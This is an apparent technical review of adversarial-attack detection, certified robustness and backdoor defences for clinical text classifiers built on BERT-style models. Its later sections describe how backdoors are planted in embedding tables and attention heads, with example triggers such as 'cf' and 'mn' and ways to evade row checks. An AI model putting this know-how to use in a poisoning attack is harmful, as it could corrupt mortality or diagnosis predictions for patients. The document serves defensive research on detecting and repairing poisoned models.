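*Learning to Discriminate Adversarial Examples by Sensitivity Inconsistency in IoHT Systems* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2023) reports that this method caught 81.5 per cent of news items edited by TextFooler but only 49.7 per cent of those edited by the BERT-based attack BAE. The method isn't designed for typos and could also work poorly on clinical notes, where rare words such as drug names are normal.

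The SIFD detector uses the classifier's output to detect attacks. An attack usually stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves the altered text close to the boundary between two labels. SIFD uses gradients to find the most influential words, hides each one in turn, and records whether the label changes and how far the probabilities move. A small classifier then uses these measurements to predict whether the text was altered by an attack.

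SIFD detected 91.7 per cent of the news items altered by TextFooler, 86.7 per cent of those altered by BAE and 85.0 per cent of those altered by DeepWordBug. The reported scores for TextFooler imply that SIFD also flagged about 10 per cent of unaltered items. It did better on long film reviews than on short texts, where hiding any word can change the label even if the text is unaltered. The study is framed around health systems, but all its tests used reviews and news. SIFD examines only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, so it never tests the effect of hiding "no". It may also miss an attacker who keeps editing until the classifier is confident in the wrong label.

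Two studies tested detectors on hospital data, but neither tested a text transformer. In *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, Watson and Al Moubayed of Durham University worked with RETAIN, the recurrent network that MedAttacker also targeted. They used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction, and trained a small network to distinguish the SHAP values of clean records from those of attacked ones.

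This detector, trained on the same attack used in the test, was 77 per cent accurate on MIMIC-III and 81 per cent on a Chinese dataset of patient examinations. To handle unfamiliar attacks, Watson and Al Moubayed also built autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then try to rebuild it, and trained them on the SHAP values of clean records only. A large rebuilding error suggests an attack. These versions were 65 to 66 per cent accurate on MIMIC-III and 53 per cent on the Chinese data, little better than guessing if half the records were attacked. They adapted well to a new attack on chest X-rays, but the health-record tests included only one attack, so only the image results support the title's claim that the method is "attack-agnostic".

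*RADAR*, by Wang, Tang and colleagues, rebuilds the records themselves. It flags a record if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original, if the two versions get very different predictions, or if the prediction for the rebuilt version is too uncertain. The uncertainty check contributed most. The classifier was a recurrent network that predicted death from 48 hours of vital signs and laboratory values in MIMIC-III.

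RADAR caught more than 90 per cent of attacked records when each check let 95 per cent of clean records through. Larger changes were easier to detect. These attacks kept altering a record until the change reached a set size, whereas a careful attacker would stop once the prediction flipped. Wang and colleagues also designed an attack that imitates the distribution of clean data, which RADAR caught less often. Applying RADAR to notes would require a new autoencoder and new thresholds, because its measure of difference compares numbers such as heart rates.

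### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a hospital classifies 100,000 records, and attackers have altered 100 of them. A detector that catches 90 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean records produces

- real alerts: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- false alarms: 0.05 × 99,900 = 4,995

Fewer than 2 per cent of the 5,085 alerts are real. At five minutes each, checking them all would take about 424 hours. RADAR could raise more false alerts, because three checks that each flag 5 per cent of clean records may together flag up to 15 per cent. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 clean record in 1,100.

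RADAR reverses the prediction for every record it flags. This didn't lower accuracy on clean records, probably because many of the clean records it flagged were already misclassified. A reviewer who checks a false alarm may therefore still find a misclassification.

A hospital or insurer can also run the detector only where manipulation is more likely. If 1 in 20 claims in an audited group is manipulated, nearly half of the same detector's alerts are correct.

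## Defences that come with a mathematical guarantee

A classifier that withstands the TextFooler attack may still fail against an attack that nobody has tried, because each attack tests only a tiny fraction of the possible edits. Certified robustness is a proof that no edit in a stated set changes the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test records that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. An attack that uses only edits in the set can't reduce accuracy on the test records below the certified accuracy, but the proof doesn't cover edits outside the set.

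None of the results below come from clinical text. Methods that add randomness work with full-size transformers such as BERT, but methods that calculate bounds layer by layer have mostly worked on smaller networks.

### Adding noise to the token vectors

Randomised smoothing makes many copies of a record and adds independent noise, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, to each number in their token vectors. It then runs the classifier on every copy and returns the most common label. The guarantee applies to this vote and not to the original classifier, so a hospital that wants the guarantee has to use the vote for its predictions.

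The proof works because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap heavily. Suppose the true label wins a share p of the noisy copies, and an attacker then moves the input a distance r. The worst possible classifier would make all its errors on the side towards which the attacker moves. It would have a flat boundary at a distance of σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the original input, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. After the move, the true label wins a share of

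Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

This stays above one half as long as r is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, give the general formula,

R = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

where p₂ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share. Setting p₂ to 1 − p gives the simpler version.

With σ = 0.5 and a lower bound of 90 per cent on p, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. In the earlier two-number example, that radius covers the substitute token at a distance of 0.32 but not the one at 1.20. To cover the distant token, the classifier would have to assign the label to at least 99.2 per cent of the noisy copies.

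The radius also applies to the whole record, so if k words each move a distance d, the sequence moves d × √k. Three swaps of 0.32 come to 0.55, which is inside the radius, but five come to 0.72, which is outside. Even a single swap can exceed the radius. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a radius of 2 covers only about 53 per cent of a word's five nearest neighbours in BERT's vector space, and 11 per cent of its 50 nearest.

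A larger σ can widen the radius but makes the text harder to classify. With σ = 1.5, BERT's accuracy on film reviews was 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues raised the accuracy to 84 per cent by training the model on light noise first.

The number of copies also limits the radius, because the tester has to estimate p from a sample. Zhang and colleagues used 100 copies to choose the label and 100,000 to calculate a lower bound on p with 99.9 per cent confidence. At that confidence and with σ = 0.5, the largest radius that can be certified is 0.75 with 100 copies and about 1.9 with 100,000, and only if every copy gets the same label. A server that classifies 1,000 notes a second would need 100 seconds to certify one note with 100,000 copies.

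An intruder who alters vectors in transit can change them by more than 0.64, the radius within which the guarantee holds. Soberano and Condes reported a figure of 88 per cent for randomised smoothing, but it is not a guarantee of this kind because they gave no radius.

### Replacing words at random: SAFER

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) randomizes the words rather than their vectors, so its guarantee covers synonym swaps directly. It gives each word a set of up to 100 related words. To classify a text, it replaces every word with a random member of its set, classifies the result, repeats this many times and returns the most common label.

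The sets for "rash" and "exanthem" might have 90 of their 100 words in common. If an attacker swaps one for the other, 90 per cent of the random copies could have come from either text, so no label's share of the vote can change by more than 0.1. For several swaps, the largest possible change is

c = 1 − (overlap of word 1 × overlap of word 2 × …)

using the smallest overlap between each word's set and those of its listed synonyms. SAFER certifies the text if the winner's share minus the runner-up's share is more than 2c, because the winner may lose c while the runner-up gains c.

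Suppose the true label gets 95 per cent of the vote and the other label gets 5 per cent, a lead of 0.90. Five swaps with overlaps of 0.9 give c = 0.41, and the guarantee holds because the lead exceeds 2c by 0.08. Six swaps give c = 0.47, and the guarantee fails because 2c is now larger than the lead. SAFER also subtracts an allowance for sampling error, about 0.05 for two labels and the 5,000 copies that Ye and colleagues used.

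Ye and colleagues nevertheless certified whole film reviews in which the attacker could replace every word. They could do this because they built the sets from chains of synonyms. If a chain had fewer than 100 words, every word in it received the whole chain as its set. Two synonyms in such a chain therefore have identical sets, so swapping them can't change the vote.

With a convolutional network, SAFER was 88.1 per cent accurate on clean film reviews, with a certified accuracy of 81.2 per cent. Limiting each set to 20 words barely changed clean accuracy but cut certified accuracy to 65.6 per cent, because the sets overlapped less. Allowing 1,000 words per set cut both to between 65 and 68 per cent, because the random copies no longer resembled the review. With BERT, certified accuracy was 87.4 per cent, although Ye and colleagues trained only the top layer. On product reviews with five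 possible ratings, the convolutional network's certified accuracy was only 24.9 per cent.

### Hiding or deleting words

RanMASK hides random words in each of many copies of a text and takes a vote among the classifier's predictions for them. It needs no synonym list. *RobustMask* (2025), which applies the idea to search ranking, explains that random masking is likely to hide at least some of the few words that an attacker has changed. A copy in which all the changed words are hidden is identical to a copy of the original text with the same positions hidden.

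In a 100-word note with five altered words, hiding 90 words at random hides all five 58 per cent of the time. The true label can therefore lose at most 42 percentage points of the vote, so with two possible labels it is safe if it originally won more than 92 per cent. If the method hides only 30 words, a single altered word remains visible in 70 per cent of copies, and even a unanimous vote isn't enough to guarantee the label. This simple bound is pessimistic because it assumes that any copy with a visible altered word gets the wrong label. RanMASK's own calculation is less pessimistic, but Zhang and colleagues describe its exact radius as impractical to compute.

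Hiding so many words reduces accuracy. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) lowered RanMASK's masking rate from 90 to 30 per cent to recover accuracy on clean news text, and concluded that the method loses more accuracy than other defences.

The loss of accuracy could be much greater on clinical notes. If a 100-word note contains "no rash" and RanMASK hides 90 words, about 91 per cent of the copies that show "rash" will hide "no".

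*CERT-ED* (2024) deletes random tokens instead of hiding words, and its guarantee holds for up to a certain number of inserted, deleted or substituted tokens. This suits typos, which can change the number of tokens. The earlier misspelling "plaecbo" counts as two edits because it replaces one token and adds another. Deleting tokens has the same weakness as hiding words in the "no rash" example. *CluCERT* (2025) returns to replacing random words with similar ones, this time for large language models.

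### Four kinds of edit: Text-CRS

Text-CRS uses a different kind of randomness for each of four types of edit. The last two columns give BERT's certified accuracy on film reviews, as a percentage. An ordinary BERT was 91.5% accurate on the clean reviews.

| Edit | Random change in each copy | What the radius counts | Light noise | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Swaps words for synonyms, favouring close ones | Ranks of the synonyms, added up | 89.6 | 78.8 |
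| Reordering | Shuffles words within groups | Places moved, added up | 92.2 | 91.8 |
| Insertion | Shuffles the whole text and adds normal noise to the vectors | Distance between vectors, plus places moved | 90.8 | 84.0 |
| Deletion | Shuffles the whole text and blanks random words | Words deleted, plus places moved | 91.4 | 89.2 |

For substitution, a word's closest synonym has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on. With a radius of 200, the attacker can therefore replace every word in a 50-word text with any of its four closest synonyms.

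Zhang and colleagues do not give a radius for the accuracies in the table. They show separately that certified accuracy eventually falls to zero as the required radius grows, so the 90.8 per cent for insertion is not the share of reviews that could withstand, say, three inserted words. A hospital would need the certified accuracy at a radius large enough to cover the edits it expects.

The shuffling is a more serious problem for clinical use. A vote over fully shuffled copies can't distinguish "pain, no fever" from "fever, no pain", because both produce the same copies. Shuffling hardly affected accuracy on news and reviews, where the choice of words usually reveals the topic or opinion. With clinical notes, it could guarantee the same prediction for two patients with different symptoms.

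Zhang and colleagues also report that Text-CRS correctly classified and certified 84.4 per cent of film reviews altered by TextFooler. But they generated these edits by attacking an ordinary BERT, then reused them against Text-CRS. When Mein and colleagues tested reused edits on film reviews, a second BERT with no defence classified 82.7 per cent correctly. The two tests used different samples, but the comparison suggests that much of the 84.4 per cent may not be due to the defence.

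### Interval and Lipschitz bounds

Interval bound propagation replaces each number in a token vector with a range wide enough to include the word and all its listed synonyms. It then calculates the lowest and highest values each layer could produce. If the true label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest, no combination of listed swaps can change the prediction.

In the two-number example, the original token is at (0.4, −0.2) and its near substitute is at (0.3, 0.1). The first number lies between 0.3 and 0.4, and the second between −0.2 and 0.1. With weights of 1.0 and −0.5, the score lies between 0.25 and 0.5. The score is always above 0, so the method certifies the label.

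The ranges can also include combinations of values that no word has. Suppose the synonyms are instead at (0.1, −0.4) and (0.5, 0.6), with scores of 0.3 and 0.2. Neither changes the label, but the ranges include the point (0.1, 0.6), which scores −0.2, so the method can't certify the record, even though it is safe. The ranges become looser with every layer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that interval methods don't scale to models such as BERT. DeepT, a method designed for transformers, uses shapes that fit more closely than boxes, but it too works only on models of limited size.

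Training with interval bounds can also lower clean accuracy considerably. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) reports that clean accuracy on film reviews fell from 89.7 to 81.7 per cent for a convolutional network and from 89.1 to 77.6 per cent for a recurrent one. Ye and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of 79.7 per cent for a convolutional network trained this way, close to SAFER's 81.2 per cent.

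A Lipschitz bound uses a single number, L, to limit how fast the score can change. If the score is m above the decision boundary, no change shorter than m/L can flip the label. In the example, L is the length of the weight vector, √(1.0² + 0.5²) = 1.12, so the score of 0.5 gives a safe distance of 0.45. For a deep network, a simple way to get L is to multiply the limits of the layers. If each of twelve layers could double a change, L is 4,096 and the safe distance is too small to be much use.

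### The Growth Bound Matrix and its successor

Bouri and Saoud replace the single number L with a table, the Growth Bound Matrix. Its entry M(i, j) is an upper limit on how steeply output i can respond to input number j anywhere in the permitted range. A change δ in the input can then move output i by at most

Σ M(i, j) × |δ(j)|

In the two-number example, M is (1.0, 0.5). Moving to the near token changes the numbers by 0.1 and 0.3, so the score can fall by at most 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25, which is too little to change the label. Training adds the sum of all the entries of M to the loss, which pushes the model to be less sensitive to changes in the embedding.

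Bouri and Saoud also state that the largest entry of M is a Lipschitz constant when distance means the largest change in any one number, but this is wrong if several numbers change at once. The largest entry here is 1.0. If that were the constant, moving both numbers by 0.4 would lower the score by at most 0.4, but it can lower it by 0.6. The correct constant is the largest row total, which is 1.5 here. This error does not affect the formula with the sum.

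They tested convolutional networks, recurrent networks and S4, a newer design that, like a recurrent network, carries a summary forward as it processes the text. In the "BERT" version, a frozen BERT supplies vectors to a smaller network. The bound starts only after BERT's 12 layers, so it doesn't limit how far a word swap can move BERT's output. For recurrent networks, the calculation covers only the last step in each reading direction, so it doesn't bound the effect of an edit earlier in the text.

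With this method, a training epoch for the recurrent network took 25 seconds, compared with 4 minutes 53 seconds for interval bounds, and predictions take no longer than usual. Bouri and Saoud report "84.3% certified robust accuracy", but this figure is the accuracy under one attack, PSO. They don't report how many texts the bound can certify.

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a limit on curvature, which is how quickly the steepness itself changes. The Smooth Growth Bound Tensor T limits the combined effect of each pair of input numbers, and the new bound is

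Σ M(i, j) × |δ(j)| + ½ Σ T(i, j, k) × |δ(j)| × |δ(k)|

The resulting guarantee can't be tighter for any given model, though they describe it that way. M already limits the steepness everywhere, so the first sum is a valid bound by itself, and adding the second can only make the bound larger. Replacing M in the first sum with the actual steepness at the original input would give a tighter bound. Penalising curvature may still improve training.

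The reported gains also depend on a change in how accuracy is measured. Bouri and Saoud attacked randomly chosen test texts, while the newer study by Bouri and colleagues counted only texts the model had classified correctly before the attack. The last column below multiplies the newer results by clean accuracy to give a share of all texts. All figures are percentages.

| Text and network | Matrix, clean | Matrix, under PSO | Tensor, clean | Tensor, under PSO (reported) | Tensor, under PSO (all texts) |
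|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, convolutional | 90.2 | 84.3 | 79.4 | 92.3 | 73.3 |
| Film reviews, recurrent | 89.6 | 84.3 | 88.4 | 92.4 | 81.7 |
| Question topics, convolutional | 72.8 | 67.3 | 63.3 | 90.7 | 57.4 |
| Question topics, recurrent | 73.0 | 68.6 | 66.4 | 89.8 | 59.6 |

On this basis, the older method did better in all four cases. The largest reported improvement, 23.4 points for the convolutional network on question topics, becomes a loss of about 10 points. Bouri and colleagues tested no transformer, and their "certified" figures are also accuracies under attack. Both methods handle only swaps that keep the text the same length.

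### A guarantee is only as sound as its synonym list

SAFER, interval bounds and Text-CRS's substitution method all depend on a list of words that the developer treats as equivalent. SAFER's list, which no clinician checked, contains pairs of words whose general-purpose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 after the vectors are adjusted to separate antonyms.

Such a list might pair "hypoglycaemia" (low blood sugar) with "hyperglycaemia" (high blood sugar), which occur in similar sentences about diabetes. The two conditions have different diagnosis codes, and giving insulin to a patient with hypoglycaemia could kill her. If a certified classifier assigns the right code to a note about hypoglycaemia, the certificate guarantees that it will assign the same code when the word is changed to "hyperglycaemia", even though that code is now wrong. Certified accuracy counts this as a success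 because it is calculated as if swapping words within the list never changed the correct label.

As with synonym encoding, the mistake can affect records that nobody has attacked, because SAFER would swap the two words at random before every vote. One wrong pair can also join two whole groups of words, because SAFER follows chains of synonyms. Context causes further errors because no single entry is always right for a term like "MS", which may mean multiple sclerosis in a neurology note and mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) in a cardiology note.

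A list can also be too short, since an attacker may use words that are not on it. In Bouri and Saoud's comparison, BERT with SAFER had an accuracy of 9.5 per cent on film reviews under TextFooler, slightly below the 10.3 per cent for an undefended BERT, although Ye and colleagues had certified an accuracy of 87.4 per cent. Both results can be correct, since TextFooler accepts words with a similarity as low as 0.7, which SAFER's list excludes. The tests may also have differed in other ways, such as the number of random copies.

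Expanding the synonym list covers more attacks, but it also adds more false synonyms and makes each record harder to certify. A safer starting point for a clinical classifier is a short list of pairs that clinicians have approved, such as the brand and generic names of the same drug. A tester can then run an attack that isn't limited to the list, have clinicians remove the edits that change the meaning, and report how many of the remaining successful attacks fall outside the guarantee.

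## Checking the stored embedding table for tampering

Adversarial training, input cleaning and certificates all take the model's weights as given, so none is designed to remove a backdoor already planted in those weights.

A developer who downloads a pretrained clinical model inherits whatever its publisher put into the weights, and fine-tuning may not remove it. During fine-tuning, a token's row in the embedding table receives a gradient only from records that contain the token. If the trigger is a string that staff almost never type, its row hardly changes. Ordinary test records rarely contain the trigger either, so the altered row has little effect on test accuracy, and testing is unlikely to reveal it.

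### Backdoors that remain after fine-tuning

In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) altered BERT's weights so that rare strings such as "cf" and "bb" would push a later classifier towards one label. They then fine-tuned the model on clean data, as an unsuspecting developer would. On short film reviews, inserting a trigger made the model predict the attacker's label for 100 per cent of the reviews that belonged to the other label. A clean model made the same mistake 4.2 per cent of the time. Without a trigger, the altered model's accuracy was 92.3 per cent, against 92.9 per cent for the clean model.

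The attack was weaker on spam, where it flipped about 58 per cent of emails when accuracy on clean emails stayed high. Kurita and colleagues suspect that the signals in spam are too obvious for a trigger to override easily. Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate and smaller batches also weakened the attack, reducing the flip rate on film reviews from 100 to 63 per cent, but the clean model lost two points of accuracy under the same settings.

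A trigger can be a real name as well as a nonsense string. When Kurita and colleagues used the names of five technology companies, the flip rate was again 100 per cent. A drug's brand name could also serve as a trigger in a clinical model, and nobody reading the note would find it odd.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, planted a backdoor by changing only one row of the embedding table. In a BERT already fine-tuned on short film reviews, text containing that row's token got the attacker's label every time, and clean accuracy stayed at 92.55 per cent. On long reviews, the attack succeeded 99.2 per cent of the time and clean accuracy fell by 0.01 points. It worked almost as well when they used general encyclopaedia text instead of film reviews, so a hospital can't prevent this attack just by keeping its patient records private. In a separate test,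 the backdoor still worked at least 98 per cent of the time after further fine-tuning on clean reviews.

### A backdoor in a mortality classifier

In *BadCLM*, Lyu, Bi and colleagues (2024) put backdoors into four models that read intensive-care notes from MIMIC-III and predict whether the patient will die in hospital. They trained on 14,068 hospital visits and tested on 3,107. They inserted a trigger, such as "mn" or "cf", into some of the training notes and changed the labels of those notes.

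The table gives each model's AUC, which is the chance that it assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. The last column shows how often the model gave the attacker's label to notes containing a trigger.

| Model | AUC, clean model | AUC, backdoored model, clean notes | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.77 | 0.76 | 88 |
| BioRoBERTa | 0.83 | 0.86 | 91 |
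| BioBERT | 0.76 | 0.75 | 90 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.79 | 0.79 | 91 |

Lyu and colleagues don't report how often a clean model would give the attacker's label anyway. Only 359 of the 3,107 test visits ended in death, so a model that always predicted survival would be right 88.4 per cent of the time. Their ClinicalBERT model, trained to label dying patients as survivors when the trigger is present, was only slightly more accurate on clean notes, at 89.5 per cent. It may therefore have missed many deaths even without the trigger, and each of those would count towards the attack's 90 per cent success rate.

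The reverse attack, which makes the model predict death for survivors, is better evidence. It also succeeded about 90 per cent of the time, and the model's accuracy without the trigger was 89.1 per cent. That accuracy implies about 339 errors, so without the trigger the model predicted death for at most 12 per cent of the 2,748 survivors. The trigger therefore clearly caused most of the false death predictions made when it was present.

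BadCLM adds a term to the training loss that makes some attention heads concentrate on the trigger, so the attack works through attention rather than a single row of the embedding table. The trigger's row may also change during this training, but restoring it might not remove the backdoor, because the heads could still respond to the original vector. Lyu and colleagues did not test this.

### Measured risks and imagined ones

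Before BadCLM, *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks* (Joe, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) reported backdoor attacks on models that predict mortality from vital signs and laboratory values. The attacks poisoned less than 5 per cent of the data and had an average success rate of 97 per cent. None of the models was a transformer.

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* gathers laboratory results for newer models. Attack success rates were 60 to 80 per cent with 250 to 500 poisoned samples in transformer language models, and 65 to 85 per cent with 200 to 400 in vision transformers. The paper lists the language models under clinical documentation and diagnosis, but the experiments used standard language datasets.

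The paper concludes that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples, not their share of the training data. If so, a hospital can't protect itself by adding more clean records. Joe and colleagues found that success rose with the poisoned share, but their dataset's size was fixed, so the number of poisoned samples rose too and their results fit either explanation.

The analysis also describes eight hypothetical attack scenarios. In the one closest to a poisoned clinical BERT, an attacker inserts 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned samples while a vendor trains a base model, 50 to 200 institutions install the result, and no one notices for more than a year. The number of institutions and the delay are expert estimates that are not based on a real incident.

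The analysis proposes a defence called MEDLEY, which it describes as unvalidated. MEDLEY runs several different models and examines patterns in their disagreements. It would be weaker if the models shared an ancestor. For example, Bio-ClinicalBERT started from BioBERT, so it could inherit a backdoor in BioBERT's embedding table, and the two models would then agree on the wrong answer.

### Verify the file first

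The developer should start by confirming where the file came from and computing its cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the file's entire contents. Changing even one number in the table changes the hash, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody can in practice build an altered file with the same hash as the original. The developer should compare the result with a hash obtained from the original publisher, because someone who altered a copy on another site could also post a matching hash there.

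Kurita and colleagues recommend checking a downloaded model's hash against the published one, but point out that users must still trust the source, since the hash will match if the publisher poisoned the model. A hospital should also record the hash of its own fine-tuned model and check it each time the server loads the file, which would reveal whether an intruder had overwritten a row on disk.

### Compare the rows with a trusted copy

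The next step needs a trusted checkpoint, meaning a saved copy of the base model from a source the developer has good reason to trust. It must have the same vocabulary. For each token i, the developer computes

d(i) = ‖ E_downloaded[i] − E_trusted[i] ‖

which is the straight-line distance between the two versions of the row. In an unmodified copy, every distance is zero. In a fine-tuned model many rows will have moved a little, so the developer is looking for outliers.

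Comparing only row lengths isn't enough, because Yang and colleagues rescaled their altered row to its original length. In the earlier two-number example, the token at (0.4, −0.2) scored 0.5, or "high risk". Replacing its row with (−0.4, 0.2) leaves the length at 0.45 but changes the score to −0.5. A length check would miss this change, but measuring the distance between the original and replacement rows would reveal it, since they are 0.89 apart.

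Distance alone can also mislead, since common words receive more updates in training and so move further. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, allow for this by ranking the rows by

d(i) / log( max(f(i), 20) )

where f(i) is the number of times the word occurs in a large body of ordinary text. Suppose a word that occurs a million times has moved by 0.9 and one that occurs 20 times has moved by 0.6. With natural logarithms, their scores are 0.07 and 0.20, so the rare word ranks higher although it moved less. In one backdoored film-review model, the trigger scored 0.44 and every other word scored below 0.1.

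For a clinical model, the developer should count tokens in clinical text. "Methotrexate" is rare in novels but common in rheumatology notes, so the embeddings of the pieces that spell it may move a long way without any tampering. The developer should also compare the model with its closest trusted ancestor. For a classifier built on Bio-ClinicalBERT, that is the official Bio-ClinicalBERT, not the original BERT, whose rows differ because of the medical training in between.

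### Test the suspect tokens

An unusual row in the embedding table is a reason to test the model. Yang and colleagues suggest inserting each rare word in turn into a small set of clean texts and looking for one that makes the model give every text the same label. Kurita and colleagues plotted each word's flip rate (how often inserting it changes the predicted label) against its frequency. The triggers stood out clearly for film reviews and toxic posts, where the attack was strong, but not for spam, where it was weaker.

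Testing all 30,522 tokens on 100 notes would take about three million runs of the model, while testing only the 200 highest-ranked rows takes 20,000. The notes should include examples of every label, because the developer doesn't know which one the attacker chose. They should also be fairly short or contain the token several times. Yang and colleagues inserted one trigger per 100 words and suspected that a backdoor weakens as the text gets longer, so inserting the token once in a long discharge summary could fail to reveal the backdoor.

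If the model has no output layer yet, the developer can examine its internal representations instead. *Patronus* (2025) inserts a suspect word into several different texts and confirms it as a trigger if each text's representation moves far and the altered texts' representations end up close together. Inserting an ordinary word should leave the representations of unrelated notes far apart.

A token can flip the label even if nobody tampered with the model. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) cites evidence that clean pretrained models can have natural triggers, which nobody planted. Some clinical words should also change the prediction. For example, adding "metastatic" to a note should raise the predicted risk of death. A clinician can rule out such words, and the developer can repeat the test on a classifier fine-tuned from the trusted checkpoint on the same records. If the token flips the label in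 both models, the downloaded weights probably aren't the cause.

### Repair the model

With a trusted base model and enough trusted labelled notes, the best repair is to discard the suspect model and fine-tune again. Zhang and colleagues designed their method for a developer who has only a few labelled examples. It has three steps:

1. Reset the 200 rows with the highest scores to their values in the trusted checkpoint. They call this embedding purification.
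2. For the remaining weights, keep a random share from the suspect model and take the rest from the trusted one.
3. Fine-tune the mixture on the clean examples.

The second step is

w_mixed = m × w_suspect + (1 − m) × w_trusted

where m is randomly 0 or 1 for each weight. Keeping more of the suspect model preserves accuracy but also preserves more of the backdoor. In one test with a trigger word, the best share to keep was about 20 per cent.

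The table gives the results for BERT as percentages. The first three rows are averages over seven attacks, and the other rows are for a trigger sentence.

| Task | Clean examples | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 64 | 91.7 → 89.5 | 100 → 16.6 |
| Long film reviews | 64 | 93.3 → 91.6 | 100 → 17.9 |
| Product reviews | 64 | 95.5 → 93.6 | 100 → 12.0 |
| Matching questions | 64 | 89.7 → 82.4 | 100 → 88.7 |
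| Matching questions | 512 | 89.7 → 80.3 | 100 → 37.8 |
| Question and answer pairs | 64 | 90.5 → 84.3 | 100 → 86.0 |
| Question and answer pairs | 512 | 90.5 → 80.3 | 100 → 21.9 |

The repair worked better on reviews than the last column suggests, because even a clean film-review model gave the attacker's label by mistake about 9 per cent of the time in Yang and colleagues' tests. The 16.6 per cent after the repair is not far above that. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 64 examples left the success rate at 100 per cent. The repair's results are averages, though, and it did fail in some cases. For example, one trigger word in long film reviews still worked 66 per cent of the time afterwards.

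Tasks with pairs of sentences were much harder. Clinical tasks that require a model to relate one finding to another may be more like these than like film-review tasks, though Zhang and colleagues tested no clinical text.

Resetting rows, or embedding purification, matters most when the attacker has changed only one row. In a test of that attack on short film reviews, mixing the weights left the attack with a success rate of 44.6 per cent, and adding embedding purification cut it to 14.3 per cent. Both steps assume that the official weights are clean, and if those weights contain the backdoor, the repair restores it.

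*Fine-mixing* also shows that repair is worthwhile when clean data is scarce. The repaired model was 89.5 per cent accurate on short film reviews. A fresh BERT fine-tuned on the full clean set reached 92.3 per cent, but one fine-tuned on only 64 examples reached 76.1 per cent.

### Newer repairs, and poisoned training records

A follow-up, *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel* (2023), proposes choosing which weights to restore instead of picking them at random. With this method, the attack success rate averaged 23.6 per cent over four datasets, compared with 36.5 per cent for Fine-mixing, and clean accuracy was slightly higher.

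Neither method helps a hospital whose own training records are poisoned, because fine-tuning on them again would recreate the backdoor. In *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) train only the embedding table on the suspect records. This changes the trigger's row much more than most, so they flag the rows that change most. In each flagged row, they replace the numbers that changed a lot with those of the padding token, which fills empty positions and carries no meaning. They then briefly fine-tune the model on clean data.

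On short film reviews, this method cut the attack's success rate from 100 to 6.0 per cent for a trigger word and to 5.5 per cent for a trigger sentence. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.7 points in any of the main BERT tests. When only 0.7 per cent of the training texts were poisoned, the method cut the success rate from 92.4 to 7.4 per cent. It was less effective when the trigger was a sentence structure, where the attack still succeeded 24.4 per cent of the time on film reviews and 37.4 per cent on news.

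Jiang and colleagues also tried restoring the flagged rows to their pretrained values, as embedding purification does. With the trigger sentence, the attack still succeeded 99.88 per cent of the time. The later layers had evidently learned to respond to those words, even with their pretrained vectors. Substituting the padding token's vector worked because it made the words nearly unrecognisable.

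Erasing token rows from a clinical model's embedding table is dangerous. If a trigger sentence contained "denies" and the method erased that word's row, the classifier might treat "denies chest pain" as "chest pain". A clinician should review the flagged tokens before anyone replaces their rows, and the developer should then test the repaired model on negated findings.

Other recent methods change the model more broadly. *DUP* (2025) first detects poisoned samples, then trains the model to unlearn the link between trigger and label. *Patronus* trains the model to represent a text the same way with and without the trigger, and blocks inputs that contain a confirmed trigger. If that trigger is a common drug name, a hospital would have to have someone review the blocked notes, which could be a lot of work.

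Developers should be more careful about averaging a suspect model with another fine-tuned model, a mitigation that *BadJudge* (2025) tries. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes backdoors that appear only after such a merge and advises checks both before and after it.

### What row checks cannot find

A row check may miss a backdoor that is in the attention layers, or one whose trigger is a writing style, a sentence structure or a combination of common words. It also fails if the trusted checkpoint contains the same altered row. An attacker who knows about the check can train the backdoor while penalising large changes to the trigger's row. Zhang and colleagues tried this against their full repair, and the attack succeeded 21.9 per cent of the time on short film reviews and 32.5 per cent on question and answer pairs. Mixing the other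 weights evidently still gave some protection.

Mixing the weights also helped against a trigger based on sentence structure, cutting the attack's success rate on short film reviews from 97.5 to 22.1 per cent. The rate stayed at 93 per cent or more with three detectors that look for suspicious words or inputs. When the embedding rows look normal but the model's origin is doubtful, a developer should therefore consider mixing the weights, or start again from a trusted base.

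Other detectors examine how the model behaves. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes two of them. AttenTD looks for tokens that draw attention away from the rest of the text, and TABDet looks for abnormal patterns in the model's output scores. AttenTD is the more obvious candidate for detecting a backdoor like BadCLM, which works by concentrating attention on the trigger.

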